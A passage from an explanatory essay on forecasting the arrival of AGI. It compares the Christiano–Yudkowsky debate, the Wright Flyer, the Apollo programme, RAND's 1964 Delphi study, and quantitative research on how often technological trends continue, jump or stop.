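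Each side accused the other of cherry-picking evidence. In another part of the debate, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the board game Go, at which DeepMind's programs overtook the best human players in 2016 and 2017. Yudkowsky saw this as a break in the trend and worried that people could always find a measure afterwards that made an event look predictable. Christiano pointed out that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014. On that trend, programs gained about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so it made 16 years of progress at the earlier rate in about five years. After making some allowances, he guessed that the program was ten years ahead of the trend.

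This was a discontinuity by Christiano's own figures, and a larger one than he had first thought. He attributed it to how little earlier work there had been on Go, much of it done by individual programmers before a large company joined in. He expected such jumps to become rarer as more people and money went into AI, and said he would be surprised if a clever new idea helped more than quadrupling spending on computing. His explanation suggests that trends are least reliable in fields like AI in 1960, which had few researchers and little money.

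### Would a chart of engines have dated the first aeroplane?

In a discussion with colleagues, Christiano asked for a technology other than nuclear weapons that had the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky expected of AGI. Yudkowsky suggested the Wright Flyer. Flight is a good test because forecasters had an obvious trend to follow. Engines were becoming lighter for their power, and people knew that an aeroplane needed a light engine. A forecaster in 1900 could have plotted engine weight per horsepower and estimated when engines would be light enough for flight.

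The power an aeroplane needs to stay level is

**power = weight × speed / (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency)**

A machine like the one the Wrights planned might weigh 600 pounds with its pilot and fly at 35 feet a second. If its wings produced seven times as much lift as drag, and its propeller turned two-thirds of the engine's power into thrust, it would need about 4,500 foot-pounds a second, or 8 horsepower. With 200 pounds available for the engine, the engine could weigh up to 25 pounds per horsepower. The best car engines of 1901 weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower.

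But with wings and a propeller each half as efficient, the same machine would need 33 horsepower, and its engine could weigh no more than about 6 pounds per horsepower. The requirement depended on how much the designers knew, as it does in Yudkowsky's argument about AGI. The Wrights didn't know enough until after their wind-tunnel tests and the 1902 gliding season, so nobody could have drawn the right line on the chart in 1900.

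The attempts at powered flight show how little engines alone settled:

| Machine | Year | Horsepower | Loaded weight (pounds) | Weight per horsepower (pounds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiram Maxim's | 1894 | 360 | 8,000 | 22 | Rose briefly, then broke its guide rail |
| Samuel Langley's | 1903 | 52 | 750 | 14 | Fell into the Potomac twice |
| The Wrights' | 1903 | 12 | 750 | 62 | Flew |

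The machine that flew had the least power for its weight. Maxim had enough power to lift a machine nine years earlier, but no good way to control it in the air. From a chart of engines, a forecaster in 1900 could have seen that lack of power was no longer a reason to expect a fifty-year wait, but not when someone would learn to steer.

Weaker versions of the aeroplane existed before the Flyer. Otto Lilienthal had glided about 800 feet in the 1890s. On 17 December 1903, the Flyer's first flight covered 120 feet and its longest 852, so that day would hardly have stood out on a chart of distance travelled through the air. Cotra explained that Christiano would expect steady progress in a different measure, one that many people were trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. The Flyer made no difference to that cost, and aeroplanes needed years of further work before they mattered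 to travellers. Yudkowsky answered that people who followed the travel industry in 1903 would have had little luck predicting the Flyer.

Both were right about flight because they were predicting different events. Christiano's measure could have been used to predict well in advance when aeroplanes would change the economy, but not when one would first fly. If the first AGI is as limited as the Flyer was, its date may be unpredictable without mattering very much. If it is already powerful, economic measures may give little warning of its arrival.

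### Two predictions from 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a test, partly because each thought his own view fitted the ordinary world. But they did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025 at under 8 per cent, and reported that Yudkowsky put it at over 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano conceded.

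Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, and Christiano had said in advance that he would count a gold medal as one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. By the same reckoning, Christiano would have gained only an eighth of a bit if no AI had succeeded. The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to date AGI, since less than four years before it happened, two people who had thought about AI for years both considered it unlikely. But Christiano had warned that it would not test trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend in machine theorem proving to extrapolate.

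They also discussed the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7 per cent a year. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day, when world growth was far below 7 per cent.

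This fits Yudkowsky's picture better, since he expected impressive abilities to arrive before large economic effects. It does not count heavily against Christiano, who had said such a proof would not surprise him much. Yudkowsky had not firmly predicted one either. He put the chance that AI would prove the hypothesis before the end of the world at about 40 per cent if the end came within five years, and 65 per cent if it took much longer.

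Christiano predicted the progress of programming tools better than Yudkowsky did. When they discussed Codex, an early OpenAI system that wrote computer code, in September 2021, Christiano expected a series of coding assistants, each somewhat better than the last, that would speed up programming considerably before AGI arrived. That is roughly what happened over the next five years. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. This was consistent with his view that such things are hard to date, but it also meant that almost no way the technology developed could have counted against him.

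## Why the Moon landing could be scheduled

In 1961 a Moon landing came close to meeting Yudkowsky's conditions for predicting when an event will happen. Engineers could calculate how fast a rocket had to fly and roughly how big it had to be. The United States had also chosen one goal, set a deadline and found the money. AI researchers of the same decade could make no such calculation, and they had no agreed goal and very little money.

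### The rocket equation

A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backward. At launch, most of what its engines push is propellant, meaning fuel and the oxygen to burn it, so burning a tonne adds little speed. Near the end the rocket is much lighter, and burning another tonne adds a lot. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the resulting formula in 1903, the year the Wright brothers flew:

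**change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, a rocket gains about 2.1 km/s each time it burns off half its remaining mass.

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 km/s. Gravity and air resistance during the climb cost roughly another 1.6, so a rocket must be able to produce about 9.4 km/s. Turning the formula round gives

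starting mass / final mass = e^(9.4 / 3) ≈ 23

Propellant must therefore make up 22/23 of the rocket's mass at launch, which leaves about 4 per cent for the tanks, engines and cargo. Such a rocket is very hard to build. If the tanks and engines weigh a ninth as much as the propellant, a rocket with no cargo at all has a mass ratio of only 10. It can then gain 3 × ln(10) = 6.9 km/s, which is not enough to reach orbit.

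Engineers get round this by building the rocket in stages and dropping each one when it is empty, so that the remaining engines don't have to push dead weight. With the same exhaust speed and the same proportion of tanks and engines, and with the work split equally between the stages, the results are:

| Stages | Share of launch weight left for cargo |
|---|---|
| 1 | None; it can't reach orbit |
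| 2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 2.2% |

Better propellants also reduce the required mass ratio. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, which cuts the ratio from 23 to about 8.5. Knowledge lowered the requirement in rocketry, as Yudkowsky says it does for AGI, but engineers could calculate the reduction before they built anything.

Engineers did these calculations long before Sputnik. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, issued its first report in May 1946, on the design of a "world-circling spaceship". Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* describes it as a detailed engineering study of whether a satellite was feasible. RAND's engineers thought one could fly in about five years for about $150 million. Nobody paid for it, and the first satellite went up eleven years after the report. Engineers already knew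 in 1946 what a satellite required, but the date still depended on whether a government wanted one.

### From orbit to the Moon and back

The same formula covers the rest of the trip. Approximate figures for a landing and return are:

| Step | Change in speed (km/s) |
|---|---|
| Earth's surface to low orbit | 9.4 |
| Low orbit to a path towards the Moon | 3.1 |
| Into orbit around the Moon | 0.9 |
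| Down to the surface | 2.1 |
| Back up to lunar orbit | 1.9 |
| Out of lunar orbit towards Earth | 1.0 |
| Total | 18.4 |

The atmosphere slows the returning ship, so that step uses no propellant. At an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, and ignoring the weight of the tanks, 18.4 km/s requires about 460 tonnes at launch for every tonne that comes home. Apollo 11's Saturn V rocket weighed about 2,900 tonnes and the capsule that returned weighed about 5.5, a ratio of roughly 530. The match is partly luck, because heavy tanks made the real task harder while dropping stages and burning hydrogen made it easier. Still, a pencil-and-paper estimate was well within a factor of ten of the answer, whereas Cotra's anchors for the computing needed to train transformative AI differ by a factor of 10^17.

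Sputnik's rocket had produced about half of the 18.4 km/s needed for the Moon landing mission, and three-quarters of what was needed to hit the Moon. A Soviet probe hit the Moon in September 1959, less than two years after Sputnik. By contrast, nobody could say what fraction of the progress needed for AGI the Logic Theorist represented.

Physics left some problems unsolved. The flame inside the F-1 engines of the Saturn V's first stage was so unstable that it could destroy them, and no theory of the time could predict a cure. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines and kept changing the design until the flame steadied itself, which took about 2,000 full-scale tests. Some scientists also feared that a lander would sink into deep dust, until uncrewed probes touched down safely in 1966. Bar-Hillel warned about remaining obstacles like these in translation. But NASA had few enough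 to work on them all at once, and it could usually tell when it had overcome one.

The Soviet Union knew the same formula and had led the early space race. Its Moon rocket, the N1, failed in all four test launches between 1969 and 1972, and no Soviet cosmonaut reached the Moon. Knowing the requirement let both countries make realistic plans, but only the American plan worked.

### One goal and 4 per cent of the budget

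NASA's planners had adopted a Moon landing as a long-range goal by early 1960, but they expected it after 1970. In April 1961, eight days after Gagarin's flight, Kennedy asked Vice-President Lyndon Johnson to find a space project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's rocket team, told Johnson that the country had an excellent chance of landing people on the Moon first. He reasoned that a landing needed rockets about ten times as capable as the Soviet Union's, so the current Soviet lead would matter much less. He thought an all-out effort could succeed in 1967 or 1968.

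Von Braun's forecast had what the optimistic forecasts of AGI lacked: a known present level, a known requirement, and a gap between them of only a factor of ten, or a little over three doublings. He was one or two years too early, mostly because a fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed three astronauts and stopped crewed flights for about twenty months.

Kennedy's goal was also narrow, and it had a deadline, "before this decade is out". Astronauts didn't have to build a base or do anything useful on the Moon, so NASA could drop whatever the landing didn't need. In July 1962 it decided to keep the return ship in lunar orbit and send only a small, light lander to the surface. This let one Saturn V launch the whole mission, but it left nothing in space for later expeditions to use.

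NASA's share of US federal spending rose from under 1 per cent in 1961 to about 4.4 per cent in 1966, and more than half of that went to Apollo. At its peak, Apollo employed around 400,000 people. James Webb, who ran NASA, had told the government that Apollo would cost about $20 billion, and it cost about $25 billion. A 25 per cent overrun is small for a project of this kind, which suggests that Webb had a good idea of how much work lay ahead.

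The date of the Moon landing depended partly on how much the government chose to spend. NASA's engineers knew the same physics in 1960 as in 1961, but their expected date moved from after 1970 to before 1970 because Kennedy was willing to pay. A forecaster in 1961 had to judge whether Congress would keep paying for eight years, which is difficult, but didn't have to guess whether anyone would make a discovery that nobody could yet describe.

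### AI in the 1960s

AI had no equivalent of the 18.4 km/s figure for the Moon landing. The closest was Turing's estimate of the storage needed, which applied only to a five-minute conversation. If McCarthy and colleagues were right that the main obstacle was programming, then AI most needed knowledge, and nobody had a unit for measuring how much was missing.

Some of AI's goals, such as beating the world chess champion, were as clear as Kennedy's, but they were all much narrower than AGI. Engineers could also break a Moon landing down into steps that everyone agreed were necessary, such as reaching orbit, docking two spacecraft and surviving for a week in space. Researchers couldn't confidently list the steps to AGI, and mastering chess turned out not to be a necessary one.

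The Moon programme had far more money than early AI research. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 and got $7,500. From 1963 the US Defense Department's research agency gave MIT two or three million dollars a year for a project that included Minsky's AI group and a lot of other computing work. NASA spent that much in under five hours in 1966.

An Apollo-sized budget probably would not have produced AGI on a deadline. Papert estimated that AI researchers would have needed 10,000 times more money to match the Moon project. If they had spent all of it on computers, they could have bought about 13 doublings of computing power, which would have put them 21 years ahead in hardware at the early rate of one doubling every 19 months. The money would have sped up whatever depended on hardware, but nobody can say how much sooner the ideas would have come.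 Von Braun could promise a landing in 1967 or 1968 because he knew what the money had to buy.

### The dates that the analogy gives

Someone who ignored all these differences could still apply the intervals from flight to computing. Counting from ENIAC's completion gave dates from 1953 to 2011, and two later events in computing give these:

| Start of the clock in computing | Gagarin to the Moon (8 years) | Sputnik to the Moon (12 years) | Kitty Hawk to the Moon (66 years) |
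|---|---|---|---|
| First stored program, 1948 | 1956 | 1960 | 2014 |
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 1964 | 1968 | 2022 |

If we use the shortest interval, AGI would have arrived by the time of the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. Choosing a different starting event in computing changes the estimated date by eight years, while choosing a different one in flight changes it by up to 58 years.

To choose between the columns, a forecaster would need to know how much of the task each early machine had already done. Sputnik is a reasonable starting point for a Moon landing because its rocket had produced half the necessary change in speed. The Wright Flyer is less suitable because it wasn't a rocket. Tsiolkovsky's formula would be a better starting point, and because he published it in 1903, it gives the same 66 years to the landing as the Wright Flyer. Computing has no comparable event because nobody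 has yet published an equivalent formula for intelligence.

The last date in the table, 2022, is the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, but this gives the analogy little support. ChatGPT wasn't AGI, and six dates spread over 66 years are quite likely to include one near something important.

### Two forecasts from the same study

In 1963 and 1964, RAND asked experts about the future of both spaceflight and automation in one study. The answers show how differently people could see ahead in the two fields. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the procedure, called the Delphi method. Experts on six panels answered questions separately and in private. Each panel then saw a summary of its answers, with some of the reasons for unusual ones, and answered again. The four rounds were about two months apart, and the forecasts covered up to fifty years. Of the roughly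 150 people invited, 82 took part, and about half of these worked for RAND or advised it.

For each event, the experts gave the year by which they thought it had an even chance of happening. Gordon and Helmer reported the median answer and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. Each panel's chart lists events in order of their median dates.

| Event | Median | Quartiles | What happened |
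|---|---|---|---|
| Global system of communications satellites | 1968 | 1967–1970 | 1969 |
| Crewed Moon landing and return | 1968 to 1970 | | 1969 |
| Computer translation with correct grammar | 1974 to 1979 | | Not common until the late 2010s |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | | Not yet |
| Crewed landing on Mars and return | About 1984 to 1990 | | Not yet |
| Making rocket propellant on the Moon | 1990 | 1980–2020 | Not yet |
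| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | 2023, on verbal questions |
| Commercial rocket transport around the Earth | 2000 | 1985–never | Not yet |

The space panel's forecasts were very accurate for the first few years. The panel expected the Moon landing to come after the global satellite system (1968) and before astronauts could inspect other satellites in orbit (1970). The interquartile ranges for space events expected within fifteen years were "remarkably narrow", which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable the specialists expected to keep. The experts were largely reporting plans that governments had already approved and paid for.

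The automation panel had no such timetable. It first considered when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked about a goal further from AGI, a machine that understood standard IQ tests and scored above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last round they explained that understanding meant only being able to answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the upper quartile to 2000.

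The experts came to agree partly because the question had become easier, and perhaps partly because they had seen each other's answers. Across the whole study, the gap between the quartiles was on average about as long as the wait until the median date. The IQ machine was expected in 26 years, but its quartiles were only 16 years apart. Despite this unusual agreement, three-quarters of the answers were more than twenty years too early. In 2023 a psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a standard adult IQ test and put its score at 155. Later systems could handle the diagrams as well.

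ChatGPT's score also shows that the question had little to do with AGI. In 1964 a machine that scored 150 would have seemed to have most of a clever person's abilities. When such a machine arrived, it still failed at many things that people with much lower scores do every day. The panel also expected robots to be widely used for housework and refuse collection somewhat before the IQ machine. Instead, the high test score came first, and most homes still have no robot more capable than a vacuum cleaner. As with chess and recognizing everyday objects, the experts misjudged which tasks would be hard.

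Even the apparent successes look weaker when you consider their dates. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) and *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) both list automatic translation among the forecasts that came true, but it arrived about forty years after the automation panel's median date.

The Delphi method had other weaknesses. Experts on one panel could answer another panel's questions, so the space and automation forecasts were not fully independent. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question in the 1964 study, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width, but this agreement doesn't show that the answers became more accurate. Harold Sackman (1974) examined the method for RAND in *Delphi Assessment* and concluded that in its usual form it was unreliable and had no scientific validation.

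The press overstated how many people agreed. Time's *The Futurists* reported that 82 scientists agreed that there would be a permanent lunar base long before 2000 and that people would have landed on Mars. But 82 was the total number of people across all six panels. On average, 14 or 15 people answered each panel's questions in a round, and some of those on the space panel presumably disagreed with its median.

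### After the landing

The space panel's later forecasts were worse than the automation panel's, in the sense that the IQ machine the automation panel forecast now exists and the Moon base the space panel forecast doesn't. The rocket equation was still correct after 1969, but the willingness to pay for space travel had fallen.

NASA began scaling back the Moon programme before the first landing. Its share of federal spending peaked in 1966 and fell to about 1 per cent by 1975. In 1968 it decided not to order any more Saturn V rockets, and in 1970 it cancelled the last three planned landings. The last of the twelve people to walk on the Moon did so in December 1972. By then the United States had beaten the Soviet Union, which was all that Kennedy's goal had required.

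In September 1969, two months after the first landing, a group that President Nixon had appointed to plan the next steps delivered its report. According to the report, which NASA has republished, people had raised questions about national priorities, the cost of crewed flight, and new goals that might look like another "crash program". The main concern was a crewed mission to Mars, though the group was satisfied that NASA had the organisation and technology for it. Nixon approved the Space Shuttle in 1972 and set no date for Mars.

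No American astronauts then flew in space between July 1975 and the Shuttle's first orbital launch on 12 April 1981. In January 1984, as *Visions of Spaceflight* (2020) recounts, President Reagan approved a space station that NASA had wanted for years. He asked for it within a decade, much as Kennedy had asked for a Moon landing. The first part of what became the International Space Station reached orbit in 1998, and a permanent crew moved in two years later. The project had a deadline and didn't depend on solving any great scientific mystery, but it had neither Apollo's money nor a rival to beat.

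In 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of the Moon landing, President George H. W. Bush proposed going back to the Moon and on to Mars. Two years later, a panel led by the former astronaut Thomas Stafford reported on how to do it. The Los Angeles Times (1991) noted that an average Mars mission would last about 1,000 days, with an outward journey of about 230 days, compared with three for the Moon. Vice-President Dan Quayle said any decisions on the recommendations were "a way down the road", and Congress never provided the money.

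Lack of money is only part of the reason people haven't gone to Mars. A crew would have to live for almost three years without fresh supplies or the chance of a quick rescue, and would receive a large dose of radiation. The thin Martian atmosphere also makes it hard to slow a heavy lander. The space panel may have underestimated these difficulties as well as overestimated the budget. The lack of a Moon base is more clearly due to money, because NASA had already shown that it could take people to the Moon and bring them back.

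The 1964 study also shows how much a decision to spend can matter. Gordon and Helmer asked their weapons panel to estimate when each new weapon would arrive, once assuming that governments carried on as they were and once assuming a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel thought a crash programme would cut the wait by at least half. When the experts then had to give a single date, which meant guessing whether a crash programme would happen, their forecasts became about 30 per cent less precise. Nobody asked the space panel for separate dates with and without a crash programme, and its later dates seem to assume that spending would stay near its peak.

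Gordon and Helmer recognized that forecasts and decisions can affect each other, and they used the race to the Moon as one example. If someone announced that the Soviet Union was about to win, they wrote, the United States might redouble its efforts and so make the prediction false. Similarly, a widely believed forecast about general AI might attract enough money to make it arrive sooner than predicted.

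NASA is now trying to return to the Moon through its Artemis programme. In 2019 Vice-President Mike Pence set a 2024 deadline for the first landing, which NASA missed. An uncrewed Artemis capsule flew around the Moon in late 2022, and in April 2026 four astronauts made a similar trip without landing, the first people to travel there since 1972. NASA's engineers know more about reaching the Moon than von Braun did in 1961, but the agency's share of federal spending is now about a tenth of what it was at Apollo's peak.

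## How often technological trends continue, jump or stop

The experts who forecast a Moon base in 1964 assumed that spaceflight would keep advancing at the same pace, but it didn't. AI optimists made much the same assumption about their field. Two disappointments are not enough to show that the assumption is usually wrong, so researchers have since collected the records of dozens of technologies, including beer and bombs, to see how often progress continued at its old rate, jumped ahead or stopped.

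### Forecasting technologies from their own past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas for predicting what a technology will cost, using between 10 and 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies. For every past year they fitted each formula to the data up to that point, forecast the later years and checked the forecasts against what happened. One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was the law that Theodore Wright, an engineer unrelated to the Wright brothers, proposed for aeroplanes in 1936:

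**cost = constant × (total number produced so far)^−w**

Here *w* measures how quickly the cost falls as manufacturers gain experience. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula by Nordhaus that combined the two fit past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

The two laws did almost equally well because production of most of these technologies also grew by a steady percentage each year. When that happens, Wright's law, like Moore's, predicts a steady yearly fall in cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. If production suddenly slowed, Moore's law would predict no change in the trend, while Wright's would predict a slower fall in costs. Few technologies in the data had a large drop in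 production, so the comparison can't show which law is right in a case like spaceflight after Apollo.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts are likely to miss. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and the shock is whatever else happens that year. Shocks don't cancel out, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. A forecaster extends the average change over the past *m* years for another *τ* years. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, then

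**typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)**

The first term under the root comes from new shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from estimating the drift from a limited record, and it becomes larger than the first once the forecast covers a longer period than the record.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 years of data | Typical error with 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 K | 1.0 K |
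| 5 | 3.2 K | 2.5 K |
| 10 | 5.5 K | 3.9 K |
| 20 | 10 K | 6.3 K |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but they were larger, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. Farmer and Lafond widened the forecast range to allow for this.

Their worked example is the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. Extending that to 2030 gives

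0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15 per watt

With 33 years of data and a typical shock of 0.15, the simple formula gives an error of 0.76 in the logarithm of the price. Allowing for good and bad runs raises the error to 1.03. The 2030 price then has about a two-in-three chance of being between $0.05 and $0.42. There is about a 5 per cent chance that shocks cancel the whole expected drop of 1.7 in the logarithm, so that the price does not fall at all.

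So far the price has fallen faster than forecast. The forecast implies about $0.25 for 2025, when panels sold for roughly $0.10 on the world market. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that prices dropped sharply between 2022 and 2025 and then levelled off. The forecast was about two and a half times the actual price, but the actual price was within its 95 per cent range.

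The same method shows how much a forecaster in 1965 could have trusted the trend in the cost of computing. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Their fitted line gives a typical shock of about 0.35 for a cost that halves every 19 months, as the cost of computing did from 1945 to 1965. With 20 years of data, the typical error 20 years ahead is then a factor of about 20. At this rate the cost falls 20-fold in about seven years, so the forecaster should have expected to be about seven years too early or too late. On Nordhaus's figures, progress slowed after 1965, and by 1985 the cost of computing was about seven years behind the old trend.

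An error of seven years is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing AGI needs, which could move the date by many decades. At least for computing power, the trend was therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much AGI would need.

These studies may make trends look more dependable than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They used each technology's full record to decide, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Even among the other 53, progress was slightly slower than forecast when the forecasts looked more than 11 years ahead. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which forecasts from both experts and formulas mostly underestimated how fast costs would fall.

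### How to measure a jump

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts looked for discontinuities, meaning jumps in one step equal to many years of progress at the previous rate. It measured each one in years:

**size of jump = (new level − old level) / previous yearly progress − years since the old level**

The official airspeed record gives a simple example. In August 1955 it stood at 822 mph. In March 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, flew at 1,132 mph, becoming the first aeroplane to exceed 1,000 mph, according to Guinness World Records' *First aircraft to exceed 1,000 mph*. Until then the record had risen by an average of 16 mph a year, so

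(1,132 − 822) / 16 − 0.6 ≈ 19 years

The Fairey Delta 2 reached a speed that the old trend would not have reached until about 1975. Its record lasted less than two years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) calculates that from then until 1965 the record rose by 129 mph a year, eight times the earlier rate of 16 mph. A forecast that treated the jump as a one-off and returned to the earlier rate would have been far too low.

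AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 21 case studies and 38 trends. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one equal to a century or more. Many of these trends were too short or erratic for a jump to be surprising. Only ten events were jumps of at least a century that also fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile.

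The size of a jump depends on the curve that researchers expected progress to follow. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a curve on which ships grow by a steady percentage. But British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that continues this acceleration.

Jumps were also much more common in measures of a product's features, such as a ship's size, than in measures of performance, which are closer to what the product is for, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. AI Impacts found a jump of a century or more in 11 of the 16 trends in product features, but in none of the six trends in product performance. Six is a small sample, but the difference supports Christiano's view that measures many people are trying to improve tend to change gradually.

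Two of the jumps suggest how a sudden advance in AI might come about. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, as a case of one missing ability holding back another. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By the time they had the range, they were already about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. Something similar could happen if AI systems were far better than people at most kinds of work but lacked one skill that nearly every job needs. The number of jobs they could do would stay low for years, then rise sharply once they gained that skill.

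The jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons had a different cause. As Grace points out, the bomb drew on a newly discovered source of energy and had an enormous budget. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The physicists who advised the US government in 1941 predicted the jump, though nobody could have done so by extrapolating from chemical explosives.

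AI has had few jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found none in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. It also found none in image recognition in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network, won the main competition and led many researchers to take up deep learning. But the image-recognition trend had only two years of earlier results, too few to give a reliable rate. Go is a more likely example, because Christiano estimates that DeepMind's program was about ten years ahead of the trend.

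### How common jumps are

AI Impacts chose its cases because they looked likely to contain jumps, so its figures can't show how often an ordinary technology jumps. To estimate this, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a general Wikipedia list and read about each one. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He judged the discontinuity to be big in 12 of the 50 technologies, or 24 per cent.

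Sempere guessed that about a third of the big ones would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and robust jump, which would be four technologies out of 50. AI Impacts' earlier studies of eight technologies on his list provide a partial check on this guess. He had marked seven of the eight as plausibly big, but AI Impacts had found large and robust jumps in only three.

He concluded that roughly 10 per cent of technologies have such a jump at some point, and that those which do have about a 1 per cent chance of one each year. For AI he raised the figures to 30 per cent and 2 per cent, mostly on judgement. The chance of a large jump in any given 20 years is then

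- ordinary technology: 10% × (1 − 0.99^20) ≈ 2%
- AI: 30% × (1 − 0.98^20) ≈ 10%

The true rate of jumps for ordinary technologies may be even lower, because encyclopedias tend to list memorable inventions, and sudden ones are more memorable. These figures suggest that a jump is possible, but that forecasters shouldn't rely on one.

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied smaller jumps in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, using 1.74 million product records to follow the best available electronic components, such as the fastest memory chips. They counted an advance whenever the best level improved by more than about 26 per cent from one observation to the next. Among 29 capabilities, 78 per cent of these bursts of progress lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79 per cent of the improvement on average. That share would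 usually be high anyway, because the periods were selected for starting with a large gain.

M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the next advance in 204 capabilities. Forecasts that included the range of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers were no better than forecasts that used only the past record. A trend can therefore be fairly steady over decades even though nobody can predict the year of the next improvement.

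### Progress that stops

In AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched 11 data series for plateaus, long periods in which a measure that had been rising stops improving. He found 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, lasting 21 years on average. The shortest of either kind lasted five years. The longest period of progress lasted 78 years and the longest plateau 53.

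Some of the plateaus followed very fast progress. Lasers raised the brightest artificial light by a factor of ten billion in 16 years, and then the record did not change for 19 years. The longest bridge span hardly grew for 45 years after 1937. Progress resumed after most of the plateaus, but several were still under way when the data ended, so the true average plateau is longer than 21 years.

Heninger identified the plateaus by eye and did no statistical analysis. His series came from a book about technological change and from the search for discontinuities, so, like AI Impacts' jumps, they are not a random sample.

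Progress stops often in Heninger's data, whereas Farmer and Lafond found it steady. One reason for the difference is that Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies that had not improved. Another is that they studied costs, while most of Heninger's series are records or measures of performance. Every manufacturer has a reason to cut costs, but a taller building or a faster car gets built only if somebody wants it enough to pay for it. Input trends such as the price of computing are more like Farmer and Lafond's data, while the best score of a chess program is more like Heninger's.

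The airspeed record shows both how progress can outlast a technology and how it can end:

| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Official record (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston engine and propeller | 469 |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 606 |
| August 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | Jet | 822 |
| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,132 |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet that works partly as a ramjet | 2,070 |
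| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | The same | 2,193 |

(A ramjet uses the aircraft's own speed to compress the air entering the engine.)

Each type of aeroplane engine improved quickly and then slowly, but until the 1960s a new type arrived in time to keep speeds rising. In 1939 an engineer could have shown that propellers were close to their limit, because they lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, but it would have been wrong to conclude that aeroplanes would soon stop getting faster.

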